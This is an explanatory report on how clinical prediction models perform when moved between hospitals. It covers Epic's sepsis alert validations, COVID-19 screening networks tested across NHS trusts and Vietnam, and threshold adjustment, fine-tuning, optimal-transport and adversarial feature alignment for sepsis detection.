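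Before training a model, developers can remove predictors that usually appear after a disease begins or doctors suspect it, and unrelated tests that doctors order only for high-risk patients. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024), a software company's clinicians did this before the company trained separate models for two German hospitals. But the company took its sepsis diagnoses from discharge codes, which do not record when sepsis began, so it could not check whether the alerts came early enough.

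### Nine hospitals with different patients

In 2023, Lyons and colleagues published a test of the first version of the Epic sepsis model at nine networked hospitals. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. Patel, Crusco and colleagues obtained each hospital's results for their 2026 paper, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*.

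| Hospital | Stays | Sepsis rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 172,929 | 4.0% | 0.72 |
| I | 34,065 | 4.8% | 0.72 |
| G | 40,571 | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| H | 33,958 | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| F | 54,206 | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| D | 64,154 | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| E | 74,963 | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| A | 233,875 | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| B | 97,996 | 12.1% | 0.56 |

The correlation between sepsis rate and AUC is −0.80, but only −0.21 without hospitals A and B. A higher sepsis rate does not by itself lower the AUC, so something else about those two hospitals must matter. Their patients may be sicker and more alike. Cancer and its treatment, for example, can cause fevers and abnormal blood counts without sepsis.

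The sepsis rate affects how often an alert is right. In the two Michigan studies, the AUCs were almost the same (0.63 and 0.62) and both used a threshold of 6, but 12% of flagged patients had sepsis in the first and 8% in the second. In the first study, the odds of sepsis were 1.94 times as high among flagged patients as among all patients. Applying that ratio to the second study's lower sepsis rate predicts that 9% of flagged patients would have sepsis, so the lower rate explains most of the drop from 12% to 8%.

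### Three definitions applied to the same scores

Dutta and colleagues tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 198,494 encounters at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in 2024, without showing staff the scores. They compared the scores with three definitions of sepsis to measure how much the definition matters.

| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | Median time from arrival to onset | AUC |
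|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 1.7 hours | 0.85 |
| Sepsis-3 | Research, and training this model | 2.9% | 4.1 hours | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | 1.2% | 5.8 hours | 0.94 |

Two hospitals with identical patients and the same model could therefore report AUCs that differ by 0.09. The AUC was higher for definitions that set the onset later, probably in part because the model then had more hours of data. *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance* (Cohen, Foster and colleagues, 2024) found that even small changes within the Sepsis-3 definition can affect a model's measured performance.

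Recalibration can adjust the predictions to the share of patients who meet a hospital's definition of sepsis, but it cannot make a model that ranks patients by their risk of one condition rank them equally well for another. A hospital therefore has to choose the definition that matters for its decisions before it can judge or update the model.

### The revised model, trained on local data

Epic released the second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many decision trees and predicts sepsis as defined by the Sepsis-3 criteria, and each hospital can train it on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it at four US health systems, all of which had trained it on their own patients.

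| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Median stay, days | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

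On the same patients, the first version had AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84, and the second did better at every site. The comparison somewhat favours the second version, because the test used the same sepsis definition that Epic had trained it on.

Differences in patients probably explain much of the variation between sites. Emory and MetroHealth had many short emergency visits by people at low risk, who are easy to rank below patients with sepsis. Dutta and colleagues found the same effect within one health system, where the AUC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. The overall AUC was higher because 68% of all encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission.

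Local training did not make the scores comparable between hospitals. A threshold of 14 caught 60% of sepsis cases at Michigan, while the threshold that caught 60% at Emory was 37. Michigan would have missed many more cases with Emory's threshold. The scores are not probabilities either. When Dutta and colleagues read them as percentages, they differed from observed sepsis rates by an average of 5 percentage points, although only 2.9% of patients had sepsis. Logistic recalibration or isotonic regression could convert the scores to local probabilities.

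Neither method can solve the problem in the last row of the table. The model's scores are unreliable in the first hour unless the laboratory has reported a blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. Catching 60% of the remaining cases at Michigan means catching only about 42% of all cases there. Faster blood tests would help with this problem more than any change to the model.

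The second version depends less on doctors' suspicions. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03. Dutta and colleagues also report no significant loss before clinicians recognized sepsis, but their AUC for Sepsis-3 was 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactate order, compared with 0.89 overall. Some of that fall may be due to the remaining patients being harder to rank rather than to treatment leakage.

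Neither study can show that the model finds sepsis that doctors would never have noticed. Sepsis-3, as both studies applied it, requires orders for cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whose infection nobody suspected does not count as a case. At the four health systems, staff could also see the alerts, so an alert might have prompted the orders that made a patient count as a case. This would make the model look more accurate.

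### How much local training contributed

Wong and colleagues could not measure the benefit of local training because all four health systems had done it. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version, without local training, on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. Its AUC was 0.86, in the middle of the range for the locally trained models. The improvement over the first version may therefore come mainly from Epic's redesign. Confirming this would require running the second version on the same patients, with and without local training.

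Tuttle and colleagues also show that the usual AUC for a whole stay can mislead. For each patient with sepsis, they took the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for every other patient the highest score in the whole stay. A clinician can't pick out those eight hours because they don't know in advance when sepsis will begin. When the researchers tested how well the score at each hour predicted sepsis within the next eight hours, the average AUC was 0.62, and the number of false alerts for each true one at a threshold of 25 rose from 6 to 24.

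The other studies obtained higher AUCs for individual predictions, 0.81 to 0.85 over 12 hours at three of the four health systems and 0.84 over 8 hours at Mass General Brigham. Tuttle and colleagues calculated the AUC separately for each hour after admission, while the other studies probably pooled all hours. Because 72% of the sepsis cases near Boston began within 12 hours of admission, pooling raises the AUC of a model that gives higher scores early in the stay. Pooling two hospitals' X-rays inflated the AUC for pneumonia in the same way.

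Silencing repeated alerts reduces the workload but can hide useful ones. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting each patient's alerts for eight hours after the first, the AUC fell to 0.53 because early false alarms had suppressed alerts closer to the onset of sepsis.

### Whether to recalibrate before finding the cause

Swaminathan and colleagues call it "reflexive recalibration" when researchers mathematically adjust a miscalibrated model without considering why it is miscalibrated. They argue that this makes a bad model look good while leaving its users unsure where and for how long the correction will hold.

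A model for delirium in intensive care overestimated the risk in a multinational study. Hospitals differed in whom they admitted and how they sedated patients, and sedation affects how many become delirious. A recalibrated model could therefore fail when a hospital changes its sedation protocol. CHARGE-AF, a model for atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), underestimated the risk in stroke patients at an academic hospital. Its developers had used a community cohort with a lower underlying risk, so other hospitals can expect the same error in their own stroke patients.

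But doctors need usable probabilities during the investigation, which may never find the cause. Swaminathan and colleagues accept that recalibration would help in many situations. In the cardiovascular trials, logistic recalibration prevented much of the harm from wrong predictions without anyone explaining each model's errors, which supports recalibrating before the cause is known. A hospital can also reverse a recalibration if it keeps the original model and continues to compare predictions with outcomes.

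The sepsis alert shows that a hospital should check how the outcome is defined and when the predictions are made before it recalibrates a model or tries to explain why its patients differ. It can check both from existing records. If a hospital had recalibrated the first version of the alert using billing codes and scores from the whole stay, it could have obtained accurate probabilities of a diagnosis that doctors had already made.

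A developer can also build a model in stages, so that the part affected by differences between hospitals can be retrained separately. One model for eye disease first divides a scan into layers of tissue, and uses those layers to decide whether the patient needs a specialist. On images from a different type of scanner, 46% of its decisions were wrong, compared with 5.5% on the original type. Retraining only the first stage reduced the error rate to 3%. This worked because experts could label the tissue layers. It would be harder for sepsis, because a medical record shows what staff measured and suspected, and nobody can label the patient's true condition at every hour.

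### What a hospital may change

A hospital using the first version can set the alert threshold, decide who receives alerts and convert the scores to local probabilities, but it cannot change the coefficients. The second version gives hospitals more control. At Mass General Brigham, Epic specified the type of model, the inputs and the training settings. The hospital system matched the inputs to its own records and trained the model on about 250,000 encounters.

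Epic recommends at least 35,000 encounters for local training, according to Patel and colleagues. At a sepsis rate of 3%, these would include about 1,050 cases. A small hospital with 5,000 encounters a year would need seven years to reach 35,000, and its patients and practices might change in that time. In August 2025, more than 100 organizations were still using the first version of the alert, while 95 organizations with 731 hospitals used the second.

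US rules allow some updates to AI medical devices without a new review each time. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued final guidance on these updates in December 2024 (Foley & Lardner, *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*), and the current version is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A manufacturer seeking authorization for a device can submit a plan that describes future changes, provides a protocol for developing and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks (Mondaq, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

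Such a plan can cover retraining a model at individual hospitals, as long as the device keeps its intended use. For a sepsis model, it might specify how many local patients to train on and how accurate the retrained model must be on later patients. The manufacturer must follow the plan exactly, and any other significant change may require a new submission.

These rules do not appear to cover Epic's model. A plan takes effect only as part of an FDA authorization, and the first AI sepsis tool the FDA authorized was another company's product, Sepsis ImmunoScore. By then, hospitals had been using Epic's model for years, and the published evaluations mention no authorization for either version. Epic's figure of 35,000 encounters is therefore a supplier's recommendation, and each hospital has to decide what test a locally trained version must pass before staff see its alerts.

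## COVID-19 screening at four English hospital groups

A hospital that cannot change a model's coefficients can still choose the score that triggers an alert. *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings* (Yang, Soltan and Clifton, 2022) measured how much this helps, and how much more a hospital gains by adjusting the model itself, when neural networks that screen for COVID-19 are moved between four NHS trusts, the organizations that run England's public hospitals.

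### The networks and the trusts

The networks used 25 routine measurements to estimate whether a patient arriving at an emergency department had COVID-19. Five were vital signs, such as temperature and breathing rate. The other 20 were blood results, including white cell counts, kidney and liver tests, and C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation. Yang and colleagues left out oxygen saturation because a reading means little unless it is known how much oxygen the patient is receiving, and the trusts recorded that amount differently.

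Each network was small, with one hidden layer. It computed several weighted sums of the measurements, set any negative sums to zero, and combined the rest into a single probability.

| Trust | Patients | With COVID-19 | Cases for fine-tuning | Cases for choosing a threshold | Cases for testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, second wave | 22,857 | 8.8% | about 280 | 145 | 2,012 |
| Portsmouth | 37,896 | 5.3% | about 590 | 439 | 384 |
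| Birmingham | 10,293 | 4.3% | about 130 | 93 | 91 |
| Bedfordshire | 1,177 | 12.2% | about 40 | 30 | 29 |

The Oxford data used for fine-tuning and for choosing a threshold came from an earlier group of 701 first-wave patients with COVID-19 and 114,957 patients seen before the pandemic. For training, the researchers matched each patient with COVID-19 to 20 pre-pandemic patients of similar age, so about 5% of the training patients had COVID-19.

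The researchers trained one network at each trust and chose a threshold at which it caught 85% of cases there. For comparison, rapid lateral flow tests caught 57% of cases among Oxford admissions. The researchers then tested each network at the other three trusts in three ways: unchanged, with a new threshold chosen on local patients, and with both fine-tuning and a new threshold based on local patients.

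Even the unchanged networks used some local data. Yang and colleagues assumed that a hospital would not share its training data or the averages calculated from them, so they rescaled each trust's test patients by that trust's own means and standard deviations. This rescaling needs no diagnoses, but it may have made the unchanged networks more or less accurate than the original scaling would have.

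### Results of the three options

The figures for imported networks are averages over the three networks from other trusts. Changing the threshold does not change the AUC, so the first two options share a column.

| Trust | AUC, unchanged or new threshold | AUC, fine-tuned | AUC, trained locally | Sensitivity, unchanged | Sensitivity, new threshold | Sensitivity, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
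| Oxford | 0.866 | 0.873 | 0.878 | 75.7% | 80.4% | 81.4% |
| Portsmouth | 0.869 | 0.889 | 0.902 | 67.2% | 79.2% | 80.1% |
| Birmingham | 0.860 | 0.870 | 0.893 | 71.0% | 88.3% | 86.1% |
| Bedfordshire | 0.915 | 0.925 | 0.902 | 86.2% | 86.2% | 86.2% |

The unchanged networks ranked patients well at all four trusts but missed the 85% sensitivity target at three of them. Using a local threshold recovered most of the lost sensitivity. At Portsmouth, it raised the average number of cases caught from about 258 to about 304 out of 384.

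Finding those 46 extra cases also produced more false alarms, about 670 among Portsmouth's 7,196 test patients without COVID-19. This estimate is based on the AUC of 0.869 and assumes that scores are normally distributed with equal spread in patients with and without the disease.

Fine-tuning hardly changed sensitivity beyond what the new threshold had achieved, because the researchers aimed for 85% in both cases. But it raised the AUC, which allows fewer false alarms at the same sensitivity. Under the same assumption about the scores, the rise from 0.869 to 0.889 at Portsmouth would prevent about 330 false alarms at 85% sensitivity. This gain is useful, but smaller than the drop in AUC that other models in this field often have when they are used at a new hospital.

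Yang and colleagues call all the options clinically effective because at least 95.9% of the patients cleared by each one did not have COVID-19. This is weak evidence because only 4.4% of Birmingham's test patients had the disease, so a test that cleared everybody would have been right 95.6% of the time.

The study covers only one disease in one country. Birmingham's data end in October 2020 and Bedfordshire's cover only January to March 2021, so differences between places cannot be separated from differences between pandemic waves. All the data predate the spread of the Delta and Omicron variants in Britain, and a network or threshold that worked for these patients might not have worked at the same hospitals a year later.

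### What a new threshold changes

Suppose a network flags patients who score 0.30 or higher, and this threshold catches 85% of cases at its original hospital. A second hospital tries the network on 1,000 of its patients, 100 of whom have COVID-19.

| Score | With COVID-19 | Without COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 or higher | 45 | 30 |
| 0.30 to 0.49 | 25 | 70 |
| 0.20 to 0.29 | 16 | 110 |
| Below 0.20 | 14 | 690 |

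The old threshold catches only 70 of the 100 cases, with 100 false alarms. Lowering it to 0.20 catches 86 and meets the target, but false alarms rise to 210, so specificity falls from 89% to 77%. Patients' scores, ranking and probabilities don't change.

The probabilities may therefore still be wrong. Of the 126 patients with scores from 0.20 to 0.29, only 13% have COVID-19. Recalibration would lower these patients' predicted probabilities, but the hospital has to flag them to meet its sensitivity target. A hospital that shows doctors the probability as well as the alert needs to both recalibrate the model and adjust the alert threshold.

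### How many local cases a threshold needs

The threshold for 85% sensitivity is the score that 85% of local cases reach, so a hospital with more cases can estimate it more precisely. The hospital needs data from patients without the disease only to estimate how many false alarms the threshold will cause.

A hospital with 30 cases, as at Bedfordshire, would choose a threshold that detects 26 of them, but the true sensitivity at that threshold could, by chance, be anywhere from 69% to 94%. The range is about 77% to 92% with Birmingham's 93 cases and about 82% to 88% with Portsmouth's 439. A hospital needs roughly 200 cases to get within 5 percentage points of the target sensitivity, or 4,000 patients at a prevalence of 5%.

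Portsmouth's local thresholds detected 79.2% of cases in the test, which fell short of the target by more than chance would usually explain. This is possibly because the researchers rescaled the test patients' data separately from the data used to choose the threshold, so the same blood result could give different scores in the two groups. At Oxford, the researchers chose the threshold using first-wave cases and tested it in the second wave.

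*Deep learning–assisted malaria microscopy with sensitivity-aware threshold optimization* (2026) describes a procedure that avoids some of these problems. The hospital first freezes the network and the way its inputs are prepared, then divides local patients into two groups. It uses one group for any recalibration and to choose a threshold that meets a sensitivity target set in advance, and the other only once, to check the result.

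Fixing the target in advance matters because "best threshold" can mean several things. In *A validated model for early prediction of group A streptococcal aetiology* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model for a severe soft tissue infection on 30% of their external patients, then looked for a threshold that would minimize missed cases. Their chosen threshold of 30% caught 62% of cases. A threshold of 20% would have caught 79%, but its specificity would have been only 44%.

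### How fine-tuning works

Fine-tuning refits the imported network on local data, starting from its existing weights instead of random ones. The software predicts the risk for a batch of local patients and measures the error against their test results, usually with log loss. It then calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats with further batches.

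Yang and colleagues set the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, to 0.0001 so that the network would keep most of what it had learned elsewhere. With the type of optimizer they used, a weight moves by roughly that amount per step, so 1,000 steps in the same direction would change it by only about 0.1.

Fine-tuning can change the ranking, the probabilities and the sensitivity at a given threshold because each weight can change separately. It can also overfit, since a network with 25 inputs and 20 hidden units has 541 adjustable numbers and Bedfordshire had only about 40 cases for fine-tuning. If several of those patients happened to have low sodium, fine-tuning could reduce the network's loss by making low sodium count as a sign of COVID-19, and the network would then be less accurate on later patients.

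Developers limit overfitting by updating the weights in small steps, stopping when the loss starts to rise in a separate group of local patients, or freezing some of the weights. Yang and colleagues updated the whole network because it had only one hidden layer. In a deep network for images, a hospital might update only the last few layers, which leaves fewer weights to estimate.

Bedfordshire's results show no harm from overfitting, but its 29 test cases were probably too few to reveal any. At the three larger trusts, networks trained from scratch on local patients had slightly higher AUCs than the fine-tuned ones, but fine-tuning was at a disadvantage because it used only half of each trust's training data. Among the fine-tuned networks at each of these trusts, those first trained at Bedfordshire, the smallest trust, had the lowest AUCs.

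### The same screening model in Vietnam

The result was different when the patients differed much more from Oxford's. In *Generalizability assessment of AI models across hospitals*, Yang, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) took a network trained at Oxford and tested it on intensive care patients at two infectious disease hospitals, in Ho Chi Minh City and Hanoi, where about 75% and 65% of the patients, respectively, had COVID-19. The network used only measurements recorded in both countries. Models with this restriction had AUCs of 0.76 to 0.82 at the English trusts.

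| Network | AUC, Ho Chi Minh City | AUC, Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, unchanged | 0.577 | 0.515 |
| Trained only in Ho Chi Minh City | 0.664 | 0.639 |
| Trained only in Hanoi | 0.608 | 0.662 |
| Oxford, fine-tuned in Ho Chi Minh City | 0.707 | 0.653 |
| Oxford, fine-tuned in Hanoi | 0.656 | 0.650 |

In Hanoi, the unchanged network flagged 83% of patients with COVID-19 and 84% of those without it. Changing the threshold can't fix a network that ranks patients at random. Fine-tuning in Ho Chi Minh City improved the AUC at both hospitals, so the network must have learned something that wasn't specific to one hospital's practices.

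Even the fine-tuned networks ranked patients much less accurately than the English networks had. English emergency departments also see people with broken legs, whose blood tests are easy to tell apart from those of COVID-19 patients. The Vietnamese patients without COVID-19 were often critically ill with another infection, such as bacterial pneumonia, which affects the same measurements. Fine-tuning can improve how the networks weight these measurements, but it cannot add information the measurements lack.

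Some of the Vietnamese records may also have contained errors. The lowest haemoglobin value was 11 grams per litre, which is barely survivable, whereas 11 grams per decilitre is common. Yang and colleagues kept such values to test the models on real data. A hospital planning to use a model should first check the units in its data, which takes much less work than fine-tuning.

### Other diagnostic models

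Recent studies of other diagnostic models mostly test one or two of the three options. Several confirm that a threshold set on one group of patients can fail badly on another. In *ORDER-DR* (2026), a threshold was set to catch at least 95% of patients whose diabetic eye disease needed referral. It caught 94% in new images from the original collection, APTOS, but 43% in another collection, Messidor-2. A threshold can also produce too many false positives at a new hospital. *Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions* (Hernandez, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested four classifiers of breast tissue at a second hospital, where their AUCs were 0.82 to 0.86, only slightly lower than at the first. But specificity at the original threshold fell from about 50% to between 0% and 7%, because harmless tissue received higher scores at the second hospital.

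The right direction for a correction can differ even between sites in one study. *Evaluating the generalisability of region-naïve machine learning algorithms* (2025) found that raising the threshold of models for diagnosing epilepsy improved accuracy at two African sites and worsened it at two others.

Choosing a new threshold helps little when the model has also become worse at ranking patients by risk. Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs*, trained networks on three collections of eye photographs and found that the average AUC fell from 0.913 on the original collection to 0.702 on the others. They then chose new thresholds using 10% of the new images (48 to 70 images each time). Specificity rose from 51% to 67%, but sensitivity fell from 73% to 61%. Their rule maximized the sum of sensitivity and specificity, which made it a poor choice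 for screening because it treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad.

The clearest evidence on fine-tuning with very small samples comes from a model that measures a fetus's head on ultrasound images instead of diagnosing a disease. In *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model*, Gao, Hart and Sullivan (2026) moved the model from hospital scanners to a cheap handheld probe. Fine-tuning on two local images made it significantly less accurate. Its error fell with more images, but even with 27 the model was not significantly better than the unchanged version. Adding one constant to every measurement reduced the average disagreement with a sonographer's measurement of the same image from 8.1 mm to 3.5 mm, but did not bring the results closer to the hospital scanner's.

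Small samples also make it hard to tell whether fine-tuning has worked. *A deep learning model based on ultrasound imaging* (2026) reports that a network for diagnosing cancerous fluid around the lungs had an AUC of 0.753, with a 95% interval from 0.596 to 0.885, after fine-tuning on 60 external images.

Larger samples take a lot of work if experts have to label them. In *Temporal and cross-site validation of an AI system for self-harm detection* (2026), a model that finds self-harm in emergency department notes was less accurate at a second hospital. A model trained only on that hospital's notes needed six years of them to match the original accuracy, and the researchers estimated that collecting them would take 6,320 hours of work. The original model's probabilities were well calibrated over the whole test period, but its sensitivity at a fixed threshold declined from late 2020.

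Fine-tuning for one hospital can also make a network less accurate at others, because the new weights replace the old ones. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (2025), a study of seven hospitals, fine-tuning on increasing amounts of data from community hospitals steadily reduced accuracy at academic hospitals. Hospitals that share one neural network should keep the original weights and store a separate fine-tuned copy for each site.

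## Sepsis predictions moved between hospitals by aligning patient data

Fine-tuning requires local patients whose diagnoses are known, but feature alignment can use the thousands of records without a diagnosis label that many hospitals also have. It transforms one hospital's data, or a neural network's internal representation of them, so that both hospitals' data have the same distribution. The second hospital can then apply a model fitted at the first. This works if the hospitals differ only in how they measure or record patient data. If their patients differ, alignment can remove information about who is ill.

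### Matching patients at the lowest total cost

Optimal transport turns one distribution into another with as little movement as possible. It grew out of an eighteenth-century problem about moving earth, where the effort depends on how much earth workers move and how far. With patients, the movement between two matched people is usually defined as the squared difference between their measurements.

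Suppose Hospitals A and B each have five patients and measure their blood lactate, which often rises during severe sepsis. A model from Hospital A calculates the log-odds of sepsis as 0.8 times the lactate value, minus 3.

| Lactate at A, mmol/L | Matched lactate at B | Predicted risk from B's value | Predicted risk after mapping to A's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.2 | 12% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 1.8 | 17% | 14% |
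| 2.0 | 2.4 | 25% | 20% |
| 3.0 | 3.6 | 47% | 35% |
| 5.0 | 6.0 | 86% | 73% |
| Average 2.5 | 3.0 | 37% | 30% |

The optimal plan pairs the values at A with those at B in order, from lowest to highest. Its total transport cost is 1.65. Swapping the partners of the two patients with the highest values would raise it to 11.25.

Real records contain many measurements, so the cost combines the differences in all of them. Hospitals also have different numbers of patients, so a plan can divide one patient's weight among several partners. If C is the cost of matching a patient at A with a patient at B, and γ is the weight assigned to that match, the method finds the plan that minimizes:

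total cost = sum of γ × C over all pairs of patients

The weights for each patient must add up to that patient's share of their hospital's data, so nobody can be left out. Hospital B can then replace its patients' values with those of their partners and use the old model. It can also move A's labelled patients to B's values and fit a new model to them.

### One set of readings with two explanations

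If Hospital B's machine reads 20% too high, the mapping divides every value by 1.2, which fully corrects the model's predictions. The patient with a reading of 6.0 has a true lactate of 5.0 and a risk of 73%, and the average risk is 30%.

If the machines give the same readings and B's patients are sicker, the same mapping makes the predictions less accurate. The patient with a lactate of 6.0 has a risk of 86%, but the mapping lowers the prediction to 73%. The average prediction falls from 37%, which was correct, to 30%. The difference in patients is a covariate shift, and the original model needed no correction.

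The readings are identical under both explanations, so no method can determine from them alone which is correct. A laboratory can find out by testing the same blood samples on both machines. Outcomes for a few hundred local patients would also help by showing whether the sepsis rate is closer to 30% or 37%.

The mapping affects calibration but not the AUC when the model uses a single measurement. Alignment can also change how patients are ranked, and so raise or lower the AUC, when there are many measurements or a network that combines them.

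### A sepsis detector with 1% of the local labels

*Cross-hospital Sepsis Early Detection via Semi-supervised Optimal Transport with Self-paced Ensemble* (Ding, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) presents SPSSOT, a detector that uses a few local labels to guide the matching. SPSSOT uses 34 variables, including vital signs and laboratory values, to predict whether sepsis will begin within six hours. The study treated two public collections of intensive care records, MIMIC-III and the data from a 2019 PhysioNet competition, as the two hospitals.

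| | MIMIC-III | Competition data |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 12,529 | 8,270 |
| Patients with sepsis | 23.8% | 22.1% |
| Six-hour records | 87,501 | 45,674 |
| Records followed by sepsis within six hours | 5.8% | 10.7% |

The researchers trained the detector on one collection and adapted it to the other, then repeated the test in the opposite direction. They kept the labels for 1% of the new collection's records, hid the labels for 79% and used 20% for testing. This left about 880 labelled records for adapting to MIMIC-III and about 460 for adapting to the competition data, with about 50 positive records in each case.

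A network first converts each patient's record into internal features, and the penalty for matching two patients is the squared distance between their features. Ding and colleagues multiply this penalty by a factor that is smaller when the two patients have the same label. If the minimum factor is 0.1, for example, the penalty is multiplied by 0.1 for two septic patients and is not reduced for a septic and a non-septic patient. For an unlabelled patient, the factor depends on the network's current prediction. With the same minimum, a predicted sepsis risk of 70% gives a factor of 0.37 for a match with a septic patient.

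Training alternates between finding the cheapest plan and adjusting the network's weights to reduce this total:

loss = 0.05 × transport cost + error on the old hospital's labels + error on the local labels + 0.5 × error on borrowed labels + 0.15 × class-separation term

An unlabelled patient's borrowed labels come from the patients matched with them. If those matches are mostly septic, training raises the unlabelled patient's predicted risk. The class-separation term is smaller when patients with the same label have similar features and the averages for septic and non-septic patients are far apart. Because sepsis is rare in the records, the researchers discarded most of the labelled records without sepsis, leaving equal numbers with and without it. They repeated this with different selections and averaged five networks.

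| Method | Local labels | AUC, MIMIC-III to competition | AUC, competition to MIMIC-III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model trained only on the old data | None | 0.608 | 0.727 |
| Best model trained only on local labels | 1% | 0.606 | 0.730 |
| Best model trained on both together | 1% | 0.608 | 0.729 |
| Fine-tuned network | 1% | 0.601 | 0.716 |
| Optimal transport without local labels | None | 0.612 | 0.726 |
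| Best competing method using labelled and unlabelled data | 1% | 0.628 | 0.756 |
| SPSSOT | 1% | 0.651 | 0.761 |

SPSSOT had the highest AUC in both directions, beating the next-best method by 0.023 in one and 0.005 in the other. The smaller lead is no larger than the variation between repeated runs. Optimal transport without local labels improved on a similar unaligned network by about 0.02, but did no better than a simple logistic regression on transfer to MIMIC-III. Plots of its features showed that it had matched some patients with others of the wrong class.

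An AUC of 0.651 is still low for a sepsis alert. The shortage of labels was artificial, because the researchers could label patients by applying the Sepsis-3 criteria to their records. A hospital that records the same information could often label its past patients this way and train a model on all of them. Ding and colleagues did not report how well such a model would perform, so their results are most relevant to hospitals where labelling is difficult.

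### Training a network to hide the hospital

Adversarial alignment makes features from different hospitals alike without matching individual patients. It trains three networks together. The first converts records into features, the second predicts the disease from those features, and the third, the discriminator, uses them to predict which hospital each patient came from. Networks can often identify the hospital very accurately, as they did from chest X-rays, so training adjusts the feature network to improve the disease predictions and worsen the discriminator's.

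A common way to do this is gradient reversal. The software calculates which small change to each of the feature network's weights would help the discriminator, then makes the opposite change. If training succeeds, the discriminator can do no better than guess, and the features have nearly the same distribution at both hospitals.

The discriminator in *An Adversarial Domain Separation Framework for Septic Shock Early Prediction* (Khoshnevisan and Chi, 2020) estimates a Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that one set of features must be moved to match the other. Training the feature network to reduce this distance therefore has much the same aim as optimal transport.

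The study used records from Christiana Care in Delaware and the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota. About 22.5% of patients at Christiana Care were African American, compared with about 2% at Mayo. Staff recorded vital signs every 44 minutes on average at Mayo and every 244 minutes at Christiana Care. Khoshnevisan and Chi argue that a network should not force differences in hospital routine into shared features. They gave each hospital an additional network for its own features and penalized overlap between these and the shared ones. They then used only the shared features to predict septic shock, the most severe stage of sepsis.

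| Training | AUC 48 hours ahead | Average AUC 24 to 48 hours ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Christiana Care only | 0.709 | 0.734 |
| Mayo only | 0.714 | 0.743 |
| Both, without alignment | 0.749 | 0.755 |
| Both, with adversarial alignment | 0.757 | 0.773 |
| Both, with alignment and separate hospital features | 0.793 | 0.787 |

Much of the improvement over a single hospital's model came from pooling the data. Alignment alone added 0.008 to the AUC at 48 hours, and the separate features added another 0.036. These gains are uncertain because the best model's AUC had a standard deviation of 0.047 across repeated tests and each hospital supplied only 1,530 visits.

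All the training visits had labels, so the study did not test alignment for a hospital without labeled data. The researchers also selected the same number of visits with and without shock from each hospital. This kept the hospital's identity from inflating the AUC, which had happened in the pooled pneumonia test, but it also removed any difference in disease rates between the hospitals.

### The limit when disease rates differ

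Suppose 10% of patients at Hospital A and 30% at Hospital B have sepsis. If the features have exactly the same distribution at both hospitals, any classifier that uses only those features must flag the same share of patients at each. If it flags 10%, it is wrong about at least 20% of patients at B, and if it flags 30%, it is wrong about at least 20% at A. Whatever share it flags, its error rates at the two hospitals add up to at least 20 percentage points.

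Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a more general limit that also covers imperfect alignment:

error at A + error at B ≥ ½ × (distance between disease rates − distance between features)²

The limit from Zhao and colleagues applies when the distance between disease rates is at least as large as the distance between features. Both are Jensen–Shannon distances, which run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. For rates of 10% and 30%, the distance is 0.22, so with perfect alignment the total error is at least 0.023. The direct count gives a much higher minimum of 0.20, and Zhao and colleagues note that their limit is not always the tightest.

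The limit matters most for classifiers that would otherwise be accurate. A sepsis model that is already wrong about 15% of patients at each hospital has a combined error of 30 points, which is above the minimum of 20, so the limit alone does not prove that alignment would make it worse. The limit applies only if both hospitals use the same classifier and threshold. With separate thresholds or intercepts, the hospitals could flag different shares of patients.

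However, they would not necessarily undo the damage to the features. Matching 100 patients at A with 100 at B means pairing at least 20 septic patients at B with non-septic patients at A. If training gives both patients in such a pair the same features, recalibration cannot separate the septic patient from the non-septic one again.

SPSSOT can create this problem through its own sampling. It balances the labelled records so that half are positive, but only 6% to 11% of the unlabelled local records are positive. Each training batch contains equal numbers of labelled and unlabelled local records, so about 30% of its local records are positive, compared with half of its records from the old hospital. If every record has equal weight, about a fifth of the matching must pair positive records with negative ones. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that they balance only the labelled data and suggest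 finding a way to balance the unlabelled data too.

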